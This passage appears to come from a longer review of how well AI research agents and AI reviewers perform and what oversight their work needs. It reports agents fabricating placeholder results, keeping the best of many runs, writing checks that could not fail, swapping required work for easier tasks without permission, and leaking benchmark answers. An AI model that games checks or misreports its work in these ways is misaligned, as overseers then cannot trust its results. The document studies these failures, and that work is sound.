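Many conclusions include an explanation as well as a result, and the explanation can be wrong even when the result is right. Eulig (2026) studied this problem in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, using a physics simulation where the agents' explanations could be checked. The AI Scientist's denoising paper had a related weakness, because it reported a real gain without establishing the cause.

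The simulation was of a light detector in ice. Charged particles that pass nearby produce photons, and the agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so photons from one short stretch of its path reach the detector almost together, followed by a few stragglers. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. A good way to tell them apart is to measure

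early fraction = photons that arrive within *W* of the first one / all photons in the event

where *W* is a short time. With *W* set to one nanosecond and the detector 10 metres from the particle's path, the early fraction in the agents' data averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received the question and instructions for using the simulation, but no hint about what to measure. None chose this early fraction, but three calculated something similar, the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The difference was real, and the agents attributed it to the compact electron shower concentrating its light at the start.

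To test the explanations, Eulig recalculated the early fraction from the same agents' data with the fixed one-nanosecond window. It was higher for muons, the opposite of what the agents had concluded. Their measure gave higher values for electrons because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, which made a very late photon more likely. Suppose nearly all the photons in an event arrive within 10 nanoseconds. If the last one arrives at 10 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 2.5 nanoseconds and may contain only some of them. If a single late photon arrives at 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains nearly all of them.

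Someone who only wanted to sort particles at 10 metres could use the agents' measure and ignore the explanation. Eulig accepts that checking results alone is enough when conditions stay the same. But an engineer who believed the explanation and switched to a fixed window would expect electrons to score higher, and so would sort the particles the wrong way round. At 25 metres, the agents' measure averaged 0.51 for both particles and no longer distinguished them.

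The three agents noticed that the difference faded with distance and limited their claims to shorter ranges. That made the result more accurate, but the explanation was still wrong. Another agent, in a different version of the task, correctly rejected a false statement Eulig had planted in its instructions. It then defended its choice of measure by claiming that the muon photons' arrival times had a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

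Across all versions of the task, 7 of 28 runs gave a correct result with an unsupported explanation, including three of the eight runs that used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Telling agents to list what could be wrong had mixed effects. None of the five Claude agents told to do this made the error, but four of them stopped using arrival times, which the question was about. Both Gemini agents told to do this made the error.

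The study covers one simulation and fairly old models, and Eulig alone classified the runs. Some classifications are debatable. For example, one of the three agents wrote that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons", which is true of the measure the agent used. Eulig read this as a statement about the underlying physics, and it is false only in that sense.

Recalculating the early fraction was possible because Eulig already knew a good measure, which researchers working on a new problem usually don't. For them, Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what happens under conditions the agent did not use to justify it, such as another distance, and then checking the prediction. This takes at most one more simulation run. The test would have exposed the other four faulty explanations, but Eulig devised it after classifying the runs, so its success rate on new cases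 is unknown. It also can't confirm an explanation, because a wrong one may happen to predict correctly in every condition checked.

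## What reviewers of the finished paper can detect

A conference reviewer usually sees the manuscript and perhaps the code, which is enough to catch some faults. For example, any reader could see that the PFN paper inferred too much from six failed signals, because the text included both the claim and the signals. Other faults can't be seen in the paper, and a checker has to read the code or the run log, or rerun the experiment, to find them.

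| Fault | The least a checker must see |
|---|---|
| A claim about all possible signals after six failed | The paper |
| Test questions that also appear in the training data | The code or the data |
| A baseline's score reported as the new method's | The saved results |
| The best of 20 runs reported as if it were the only one | The run log |
| A gain that came from a lucky random seed | A rerun with other seeds |

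A check that takes more resources does not replace one that takes fewer. Rerunning the same program on the same data would reproduce a duplicated test set exactly, and no rerun would narrow a claim that is too broad.

### The AI Scientist's three workshop papers

In 2025, Sakana's team submitted three manuscripts written by version 2 of The AI Scientist to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The workshop was part of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and its organisers had agreed to the trial. Reviewers knew that an AI system had written some of the 43 papers under review, but not which ones.

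One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45% of the papers. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues had decided beforehand to withdraw all three. The other two fell short of acceptance. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the manuscripts themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, and the main conference accepted 32% that year.

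The successful manuscript was the arithmetic paper, with its duplicated test questions. A reviewer who read only the manuscript could not have counted the duplicates. The duplicates matter even though the paper reported a negative result, because if a network can answer half the questions from memory, a method for improving generalisation has less room to show an effect.

Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, told the Science Media Center Germany that not all scientists would regard a study accepted in the trial as a peer-reviewed article, according to DW.

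### What an acceptance shows

At a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, at least one of three average papers would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time. One acceptance out of three therefore doesn't show that the system's papers were as good as the average submission, and it is only weak evidence that they were worse.

This calculation is possible because the team disclosed all three submissions and sent papers to no other venue. Suppose instead that a system's papers each have a 10% chance of acceptance, and its developer submits 20 and announces only the successes. The developer will have at least one acceptance to announce 88% of the time. Readers would learn almost nothing about the system's typical paper from that announcement, even though it would be true.

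Before submission, Sakana's team also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three papers for their fit with the workshop's topic, their formatting, and whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a good reason to believe the system wrote the papers, but it doesn't show what share of its papers would pass review. By judging the code, the team had also already done part of the checking that reviewers could not do from the manuscript.

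Humans can also check the work inside the pipeline. The Zochi system had a paper accepted at the main ACL 2025 conference, a prestigious venue for language-processing research. According to Luo and colleagues, experts must approve Zochi's work at three points before it continues, so the acceptance reflects their judgement as well as the system's.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, avoids the problem of hidden attempts by reporting all five runs. After a pilot run, Fujimura froze the system and preregistered the other four. Each run produced a paper whose results others can recompute. During each run, a reviewer from another model family reran the study from its records before the agent revised the paper. The outside verdicts, which placed all five papers at or near workshop level, are weaker evidence because they came from AI reviewers that read only the papers.

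### How consistent reviewers are

The AI Scientist's own Automated Reviewer also works from the finished paper. It generates five reviews, and a language model acting as area chair then weighs them and makes a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. They included papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended, to test it on decisions that couldn't have been in that data.

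For a human comparison, they used the NeurIPS 2021 consistency experiment, in which two groups of reviewers independently judged the same submissions.

| | Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% |

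Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives about 50%. Yamada and colleagues describe the Automated Reviewer's performance on this measure as comparable with that of human reviewers.

Human peer review depends partly on chance. One group of reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers that the other group accepted.

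Human reviewers also err more often by rejecting good papers, and the Automated Reviewer by accepting bad ones. Suppose a conference would accept 32 of 100 submissions. A second group with the human error rates would accept 15 of those 32 and 12 of the other 68, so 57% of its acceptances would match the conference's. The Automated Reviewer would accept 27 of the 32 but also 35 of the other 68, so only 43% of its acceptances would match. The Automated Reviewer is therefore considerably worse at filtering out bad papers than the equal scores suggest.

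Part of the difference may come from each reviewer's threshold for acceptance, since the two conferences accepted different shares of papers. The leniency also depends on the model, since the GPT-4o version that Beel's team tested was far stricter.

Conference committees judge novelty and importance as well as validity, and they reject many sound papers, so their decisions don't reliably show whether a paper is valid. A program that predicted those decisions perfectly would still miss every duplicated test set that the committees had missed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that AI reviewers have accepted unsound papers written to persuade them.

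### The same audit with and without the records

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to the code and logs improves fault detection. They collected projects by AI scientist systems and had a judge model look for five faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, post-hoc selection, and undisclosed changes to the dataset. For each fault, half of the projects had it. The judge received the task description, rules for recognising the fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

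The judge was right 53.7% of the time from the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time with the logs and code. These figures come from the version published in October 2026. The study's first version, which covered four faults, reported 51% and 74%.

Luo and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The judge scored 0.42 when it saw only the paper and 0.81 when it had the records. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply that the judge flagged about a third of the faulty projects and a quarter of the clean ones with only the paper, and about 79% of the faulty projects and 16% of the clean ones with the records.

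A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a project is free of the fault by about 1.1 (0.74/0.67) if the judge saw only the paper, and by about 4 (0.84/0.21) if the judge had the records. If 30% of all projects were free of the fault, a project that passed would have a 32% chance of being free of it when judged on the paper alone, and a 63% chance when judged with the records.

Some of this gap comes from the researchers' method. Poor benchmark choices and post-hoc selection arose naturally in the systems' work. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent, so the researchers planted them by changing code, intermediate results or records of the evaluation. Some dataset changes arose naturally and others were planted. Even a perfect reader cannot find a leak planted in the code if the manuscript is left unchanged. But the records improved detection of all five faults, including the two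 that arose naturally.

The 81.5% also comes from a judge that had been told what to look for. Luo and colleagues caution that their method is not a general auditor and may miss faults that no rule covers. They still recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code for automated research, with allowances for storage costs and proprietary systems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which draws on its developers' experience building a research pipeline, similarly recommends checking every stage against raw data and logs instead of a language model's interpretation of them.

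### Why the paper cannot reveal selection

Suppose a research team tests one method once and it scores 82%, while a pipeline tests 20 methods and the best also scores 82%. Both can report that their method scored 82% on the test set, describe the method accurately and release its code.

The two papers could be identical, in which case even an expert reader couldn't tell which one came from the search. If half of all such papers come from searches, reading one leaves the probability that it did at 50%. Reading the code for the winning method doesn't help either, because that code is the same in both cases.

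The team's log contains one result and the pipeline's contains 20, so an auditor can compare the pipeline's reported score with the others. A test on fresh data would probably show that the reported score was too high, but not why.

A more careful reviewer may notice most faults in a paper, such as a missing baseline or a strange number, but post-hoc selection is different because the reviewer cannot recover runs that the paper leaves out.

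### Agents that check their own work

An agent that reviews its own project has the paper, the code and the log, and it can rerun anything. No other reviewer has better access, but access alone doesn't make the agent the best checker.

Lee and colleagues read the complete records of 64 randomly chosen runs from *Into the Unknown*. In 58, the agent checked its work too leniently, either treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but only noted the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

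In this test, the researchers stopped relaunching an agent once it judged its work complete, so an agent that judged its work too leniently lost its remaining rounds.

The counts do not show how much lenient checking contributed to the failures. No paper in the benchmark met all the conditions, so there were no fully successful runs to compare with the failures on how often lenient checking occurred.

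In one case where such a check went wrong, an agent running Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. It wrote a launcher, a program that starts experiments from a list, but the list included the four families only at setting 7.

The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished. This completion checker took its list of required runs from the launcher, so it calculated

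missing runs = runs on the launcher's list − finished runs

Every run on the list had finished. The checker reported "41/41" and no missing outputs. It should have calculated

missing runs = runs in the original plan − finished runs

which would have revealed the four runs at setting 6 that the agent never started.

The checker used the same list as the program it was checking, so it could not detect errors in that list. A programmer who looked at the checker alone might well approve of it, because sharing one list between two programs is normally good practice and keeps them consistent. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews and never compared it with the plan.

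In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on an 80/20 train-test split but did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed its target for learning from few examples and performed worse on all three materials used to test transfer. The agent then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its experimental records were complete. That check could pass whether or not the method worked, so it did not show whether the agent had met its goal.

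Lee and colleagues criticize the agent for no longer pursuing its assigned objective, but they do not object to negative findings. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved similarly when they answered criticism with caveats.

Readers of the finished paper also notice flaws that a detailed checklist misses. When the scientists behind the problems read some of the agents' papers, they made 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact. The grading criteria covered 75% of these, and the automated judge agreed with the scientists on 64% of those. The judge therefore reproduced only about half of the scientists' criticisms, even though it could inspect the code and logs, while the scientists had judged the papers.

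### A society of 936 agents

In a much larger experiment, reported in the November 2026 preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, agents could check one another. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, led the work, and Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small open-weight language models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

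The agents were good at checking numbers. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, most papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The ledger may partly explain the difference, because it required agents to record where each number came from.

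They could also find serious faults by reading code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When its referees stopped working because their credit had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in all three:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
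- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Self-checks can therefore work when something prompts the agent to look for a specific fault in the code.

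### Objections that somebody has to run

The journal's ordinary referees, who saw only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though those versions openly disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one." Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but an objection that appears almost as often after the correction as before it does little to help an editor identify the broken drafts.

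The researchers tested other text-only judges in 21 configurations, and all of them failed a more basic sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. Many of the agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots, so adding more agents would have helped less than their number suggests.

Testing the referees' text-only criticism against the studies' data made it much more useful. A guest editor turned 276 of their objections into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 objections that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

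The referees' severity labels were somewhat informative, since half of the major objections overturned the paper's main claim, compared with one in five minor objections. But an editor who relied on the labels alone would have made many mistakes in both directions.

These results also show that recomputing a number can confirm that it came from the data, but not that it supports the claim. The agents reproduced every headline finding they recomputed, yet many conclusions failed when the guest editor ran a new analysis. A reviewer can test whether a number supports a claim by writing a script that checks an objection.

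The same distinction applies to the study's comparison with human research. Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' papers and 202 matched human preprints on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored about two points higher on experimental rigour and on how well claims matched the evidence, while human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly describes the agents' research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance.

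The rigour scores deserve caution because the two Gemini models read only the text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers.

Running code helped least with interpretation. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a non-significant difference as proof of no effect.

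In the opening example, the new method's lead of 0.8 points over the baseline was not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to +2.3 points, so the new method could easily be two points better. A checker that reran the analysis would get the same averages and standard error, and would find nothing wrong unless it also read the sentence claiming that the methods perform equally well.

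Agents sometimes mistook a technical fault for a discovery. When a server received too many requests and returned thousands of error messages, one agent plotted the errors and presented them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

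## Stronger models, human error rates and the case for human direction

Many of the worst results in tests of automated research came from models that are now old. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported synthetic or placeholder results in eight of ten tasks, and GPT-4o wrote the experiment on e-fold cross-validation that never varied the number of folds. One could reasonably conclude that these failures come from the models' weakness and will disappear as models improve.

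### Failures that shrink and failures that persist

Newer models misreport their work less. In *Into the Unknown*, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed on integrity, while six of the nine agents had no paper that passed. Yet no paper by any agent met all the conditions. Lee and colleagues note that about half of their problems are exploratory, such as finding where a theory of plasma stops making correct predictions. On these, an agent has no single score to optimise and must decide which experiment would answer the question before running it.

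Coding ability can improve very quickly when somebody else has planned the right steps, because small gains on each step can produce large gains on the whole project. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SciCode, a test in which experts divided 65 scientific programming problems into 288 parts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 26.0% of the parts but only 4.6% of the whole problems. Problems have between four and five parts on average, so if the parts failed independently, raising the success rate on each part from 80% to 95% would raise the rate on whole problems from about 37% to 80%.

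The agents in the shadow evaluations had to choose their own steps. They did the engineering without trouble but failed on judgement. A second model in a different harness repeated most of these failures.

The physicist John Sous describes a similar gap. His team had Yale physicists regrade models' answers to physics benchmarks. They found that many low scores came from faulty benchmarks and that the leading models were close to the maximum on several. But in *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) writes that the same models still drift during a research project, make inconsistent choices, forget what they have already established and struggle to find the next meaningful step. This is one expert's impression. *Plausible but Wrong*, a case study of agents in astrophysics, tested the point more directly. The system performed well on well-specified tasks but worse on problems designed to probe the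 limits of its reasoning, often with no visible sign of an error.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

The best figures on recent progress come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which estimated how often the company's coding agents finish the research tasks staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

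Success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise in success cannot be attributed to better models alone. For example, if agents did only these two kinds of work and never improved, a shift from all model-serving code to 39% monitoring would raise their success rate from 25% to 46%.

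Completing a task doesn't guarantee a valid conclusion. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The agents' judgement may therefore be improving too, although a few interviews are a much less precise measure of judgement than the task figures are of engineering.

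### Why a high score does not settle an open question

Agents do best when a program can score their results. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had up to 12 hours to improve each of 100 working scientific programs, and beat the experts' versions on hidden tests in 86 cases. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, at under $3 a problem. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day, according to the paper quoted in Tabarrok's *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026).

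Agents have also succeeded at longer projects of this kind. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (Wen and colleagues, 2026), agents work in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Kirgis and colleagues list it among projects with an automatic score and note its reported improvement over a limited human comparison.

These are real achievements, and the hidden tests protect against some of the faults in automated papers, because an agent gains nothing by describing a bad program favourably. But whoever sets a scored task has already made several research decisions, including choosing the question, deciding what evidence would answer it and writing a program to detect failure. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can't "hill-climb", or improve a score step by step, towards choosing its hypotheses or recognising that it should start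 again.

In the PFN study, the agent had to decide for itself whether six failed detectors were enough to conclude that no detector could exist, and it decided badly. If it had been given a scoring program that tested each proposed detector on a hidden collection of naturally shifted datasets, all six would have scored low and a paper arguing that no detector could exist would have received no credit. The agent would then have had a strong reason to try a seventh.

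Weak-to-strong training experiments stand in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers can score the experiments because they have the correct answers, which they withhold from the strong model during training. In the situation the experiments represent, nobody has the answers. A higher score shows that a method works better on the tasks tested, but researchers need separate evidence that it would work where no one can check.

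Rising scores are weak evidence about the decisions they don't measure, but this doesn't show that agents can't do open-ended research. The best evidence would be more shadow evaluations with newer models, and two papers are a very small start.

### Errors in published papers

Another defence of automated research is that human papers are no better. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in papers from the leading machine learning venues NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It counted only objectively verifiable errors, such as a wrong equation, and did not assess novelty or importance.

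*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that the checker found an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. More than half of the errors were in the mathematics. Most were minor, but 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of the ICLR papers had at least one that could affect how a reader interprets the results. The average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

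About 83% of the errors the checker reported were real, and it missed about 40% of real errors. If both rates hold for ordinary papers, about 3.9 of the 4.7 errors reported per paper were real, and the average paper contained about 6.5, so the true count is higher than the reported one.

程 also describes an attempt to reproduce results from ICML 2026, another leading conference. In July 2026, an American company that audits research ran AI agents on all 168 papers selected for oral presentation. Of these, 92 made at least five claims that could be checked. The agents reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 cases, and at least 80% in only eight.

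Some of the faults resemble those in automated papers. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the released model. Another included a table of results from a judge model that appeared nowhere in its code. Other failures, such as missing files and incompatible software versions, are little evidence of whether the paper was right. Four papers depended on models that providers had withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

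程's article opens with the claim that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced, which counts a paper as a failure if the agents reproduced 40% or less of its claims. The agents may have caused some of these failures. Suppose a paper makes six sound claims and an agent has a 60% chance of reproducing each one. The agent would reproduce at least 80% of the claims in only about 23% of such papers. But it would reproduce more than 40% of the claims in about 82% of them, compared with 37% in the audit, so agent failures at this rate could not explain the whole result.

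### When the audit is wrong

A November 2026 audit of astrophysics papers shows how misleading such a count can be. A widely shared post on X said Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published papers. The project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the audit screened the 50,000 papers only for surface problems, such as copied text, retractions and traces of chatbot output, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a detailed reading of 659 papers, 200 of them chosen because they were the most cited. That is 1.3 major errors per paper, in a sample that does not represent the field.

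Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the errors in papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how a galaxy's mass relates to its content of heavy elements. According to the audit, the paper's simulations agreed with observations only because the comparison mixed different calibrations, the formulas that convert a galaxy's light into an estimate of its composition.

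Torrey thought "simulations match observations" was perhaps generous, but supported by the evidence and not an error. He had little reason to defend the original claim, since he had co-written a paper criticising it. The audit's proposed correction was barely readable and relied too much on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid using alone. The audit had treated a debatable judgement about the strength of a claim as a mistake.

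Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors were the AI's own, and that people ended up spending their time correcting them. Torrey checked only a few of the 872, so nobody can calculate from his examples what share of the list is wrong.

AI checks have done better elsewhere. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. It flagged mistakes in five, one of them his own, and all five were real. Five is too few to establish high reliability, since a checker that is right about only 55% of the papers it flags would still be right five times in a row about 5% of the time. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because an expert can usually settle whether a proof contains an error.

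Models have become much better at finding errors in papers. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems that models reported were among the known errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) reported in *Verifying the Verifiers* that, by July 2026, a model had found 99% of the errors in economics papers that contained one each, though detection fell when a paper contained several. Гоменюк (2026) reported in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that Claude Opus 5.5 also reached 99% on methodological errors in clinical studies and outperformed people.

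A high detection rate does not by itself make an error count reliable, because a checker that flagged every sentence as wrong would detect 100% of errors. To estimate how many errors a literature contains, an auditor also needs to know how many of the flags are false alarms, preferably by having experts check a random sample of them.

### What a fair comparison would need

The 31% of NeurIPS papers with a potentially serious error is not directly comparable to the 84% of papers in *Into the Unknown* that failed on integrity. The 31% comes from a checker that read finished papers, while the 84% comes from a judge that compared papers with code and logs and failed them for any of about 18 faults. Human papers might do much worse if someone inspected all the work behind them.

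A fair test would apply the same criteria to human and AI researchers, with the same access to records and with authorship hidden. Few human researchers keep a complete log of their abandoned attempts, so some would have to agree in advance to record their work. The test would also have to select papers from both groups in the same way. Published papers have passed peer review, and their authors chose to submit them, while *Into the Unknown* counted every paper an agent produced. The ICML audit was also selective, covering only papers that the conference had chosen for talks.

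The time allowed and the number of attempts matter as much. Zhang and colleagues describe RE-Bench, in which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at machine-learning engineering tasks. Its 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not the result of one person working for 32 hours. In another benchmark, a model from 2024 reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts at data-science competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it did so at least once in 34.1% of them. If the competitions had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the figure would have been about 77%, so repeated attempts must often have failed on the same competitions.

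Comparisons of ideas can have the same problem. In a study that Zhang and colleagues review, experts rated AI-generated research proposals as more novel than human ones. The AI system had generated many ideas and selected among them, while each human researcher contributed one.

The human group is also becoming hard to find. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) discusses a study which estimates that more than half of recent astronomy papers were written with the help of a language model, though only a tiny fraction disclose this. The estimate is based on the unusual frequency of certain words, and nobody can observe how common those words would be if language models had never appeared.

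AI checking may already be lowering human error rates. Many mathematicians now run drafts through a model before posting them. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) compares papers posted before August 2026 with papers from August and September. A search for counterexamples found a major error, one that requires reworking a central claim, in 5.95% of the 656 earlier papers and 1.46% of the 137 later ones. Only two of the later papers had such an error, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

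If a fair test found equal error rates, it would show that automated papers deserve about as much trust as human ones, which would help readers decide how much to check. The invalid conclusions would still be invalid, and the volume of papers would still be a problem. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project generated 1,000 economics papers in four months, and the team could not review them all by hand because of the cost of skilled labour.

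### The argument for human direction

Many researchers conclude from these failures that people should choose the steps of a project and decide how they fit together, while agents carry them out. This argument holds only if the most serious faults arise in the connections between steps, a person who holds the whole question in mind can catch them, and people can spare the time this takes.

The evidence for the first premise is good. One agent compared two forecasting methods after giving past values to only one of them, though each of its choices was defensible alone. Other agents reran training and kept the best score. In the PFN study, the mistake was drawing a general conclusion from six failed tests.

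Some evidence also supports the second. Beel's team recognised the impossible result for e-fold cross-validation because they knew what the method was for, and Nguyen spotted the leap in the PFN paper. But these people had spent months or years on the same questions, and they were judging someone else's work. A person directing an agent on a new problem has neither advantage.

Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, reports a case in which an expert's direction was not enough. The astrophysicist and science communicator Paul Sutter presented work to colleagues without noticing that it contained AI hallucinations, and one of the colleagues spotted them. The case suggests that review by someone outside the project may be more useful than closer supervision by the expert directing it.

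### People fork too

Human direction can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent. A researcher who reads an agent's results and then suggests the next analysis is making choices that depend on the data, as in Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths. In the many-analyst studies, competent people working without AI reached different answers from the same data. Agents also respond to what their users want, so a person who hopes for a particular result can steer the search towards it without asking for anything improper.

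As with preregistration, when decisions are made matters more than who makes them. A person's hopes have much less influence on the outcome if the person directs the project before seeing any results than if they step in after each one. At the end, the person can check whether the experiments support the conclusion as written, which limits the claim without selecting among results.

Another objection is that the supervisor need not be human. If models find methodological errors better than people do, a second agent might also be better at connecting the steps of a project. The shadow evaluations suggest that a supervisor needs more than skill at finding faults. A reviewing subagent identified the central flaw in the PFN paper, and the main agent responded by adding caveats. A human supervisor could have rejected the paper and ordered new experiments. A harness could give a reviewing agent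 the same power, so the example supports having a supervisor with authority over the project. It supports a human supervisor only as long as people are better at judging when to use that authority.

### Attention and delay

The time human direction takes depends on how much work each person has to oversee. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking those roughly 46 hours of work would have less than three minutes for each hour. Running time is a poor measure of how much there is to read, since an agent may spend hours waiting for a program to finish, but nobody could inspect every step at that pace.

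Checking can fall behind even when results are formal and experts are watching. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

A sensible response is to have people focus on the places where a fault would matter most. Automated checkers could help find those places, and they are becoming very cheap. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott estimate that the lowest price of detecting half the errors in a paper fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. But they found that the checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding when a person could safely skip a paper.

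Oversight can also hold back good work. Requiring human approval of each idea would have slowed Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents, which outperformed experienced researchers, and might have stopped some of the best ideas. In a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues describe, ratings of how innovative a method was had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well it worked. Such ratings do not measure usefulness directly, but the result is a reason to be wary of rejecting methods because they look unpromising. Where a hidden test can score the result, human approval of the intermediate steps adds little and may do a lot of harm.

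### Few direct comparisons

Few experiments directly test whether human direction makes conclusions more valid. The shadow evaluations come close, because a human team and an agent worked on the same question. Nguyen's team found a detector that partly worked, and the agent found none. But the humans had months and the agent had six days, and one of the humans graded the agent's paper.

A better experiment would randomly assign agents to three groups and give each group the same question, model and computing budget. The first group would work alone. In the second, a person would approve the plan and the final claim, and in the third, a second agent would approve them instead. Graders would then examine each paper, its code and its logs without knowing which group produced it. The experiment would also have to record the hours people spent, since a small gain in validity might not justify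 doubling the human work.

For now, the most successful reports of delegated research involve human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the "automated research intern" that OpenAI set as its goal for September 2026. People direct its work and give it clearly specified tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher days. Because a person defines the question before such an agent starts, its success is weak evidence of what would happen if no one did.

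### Alignment research

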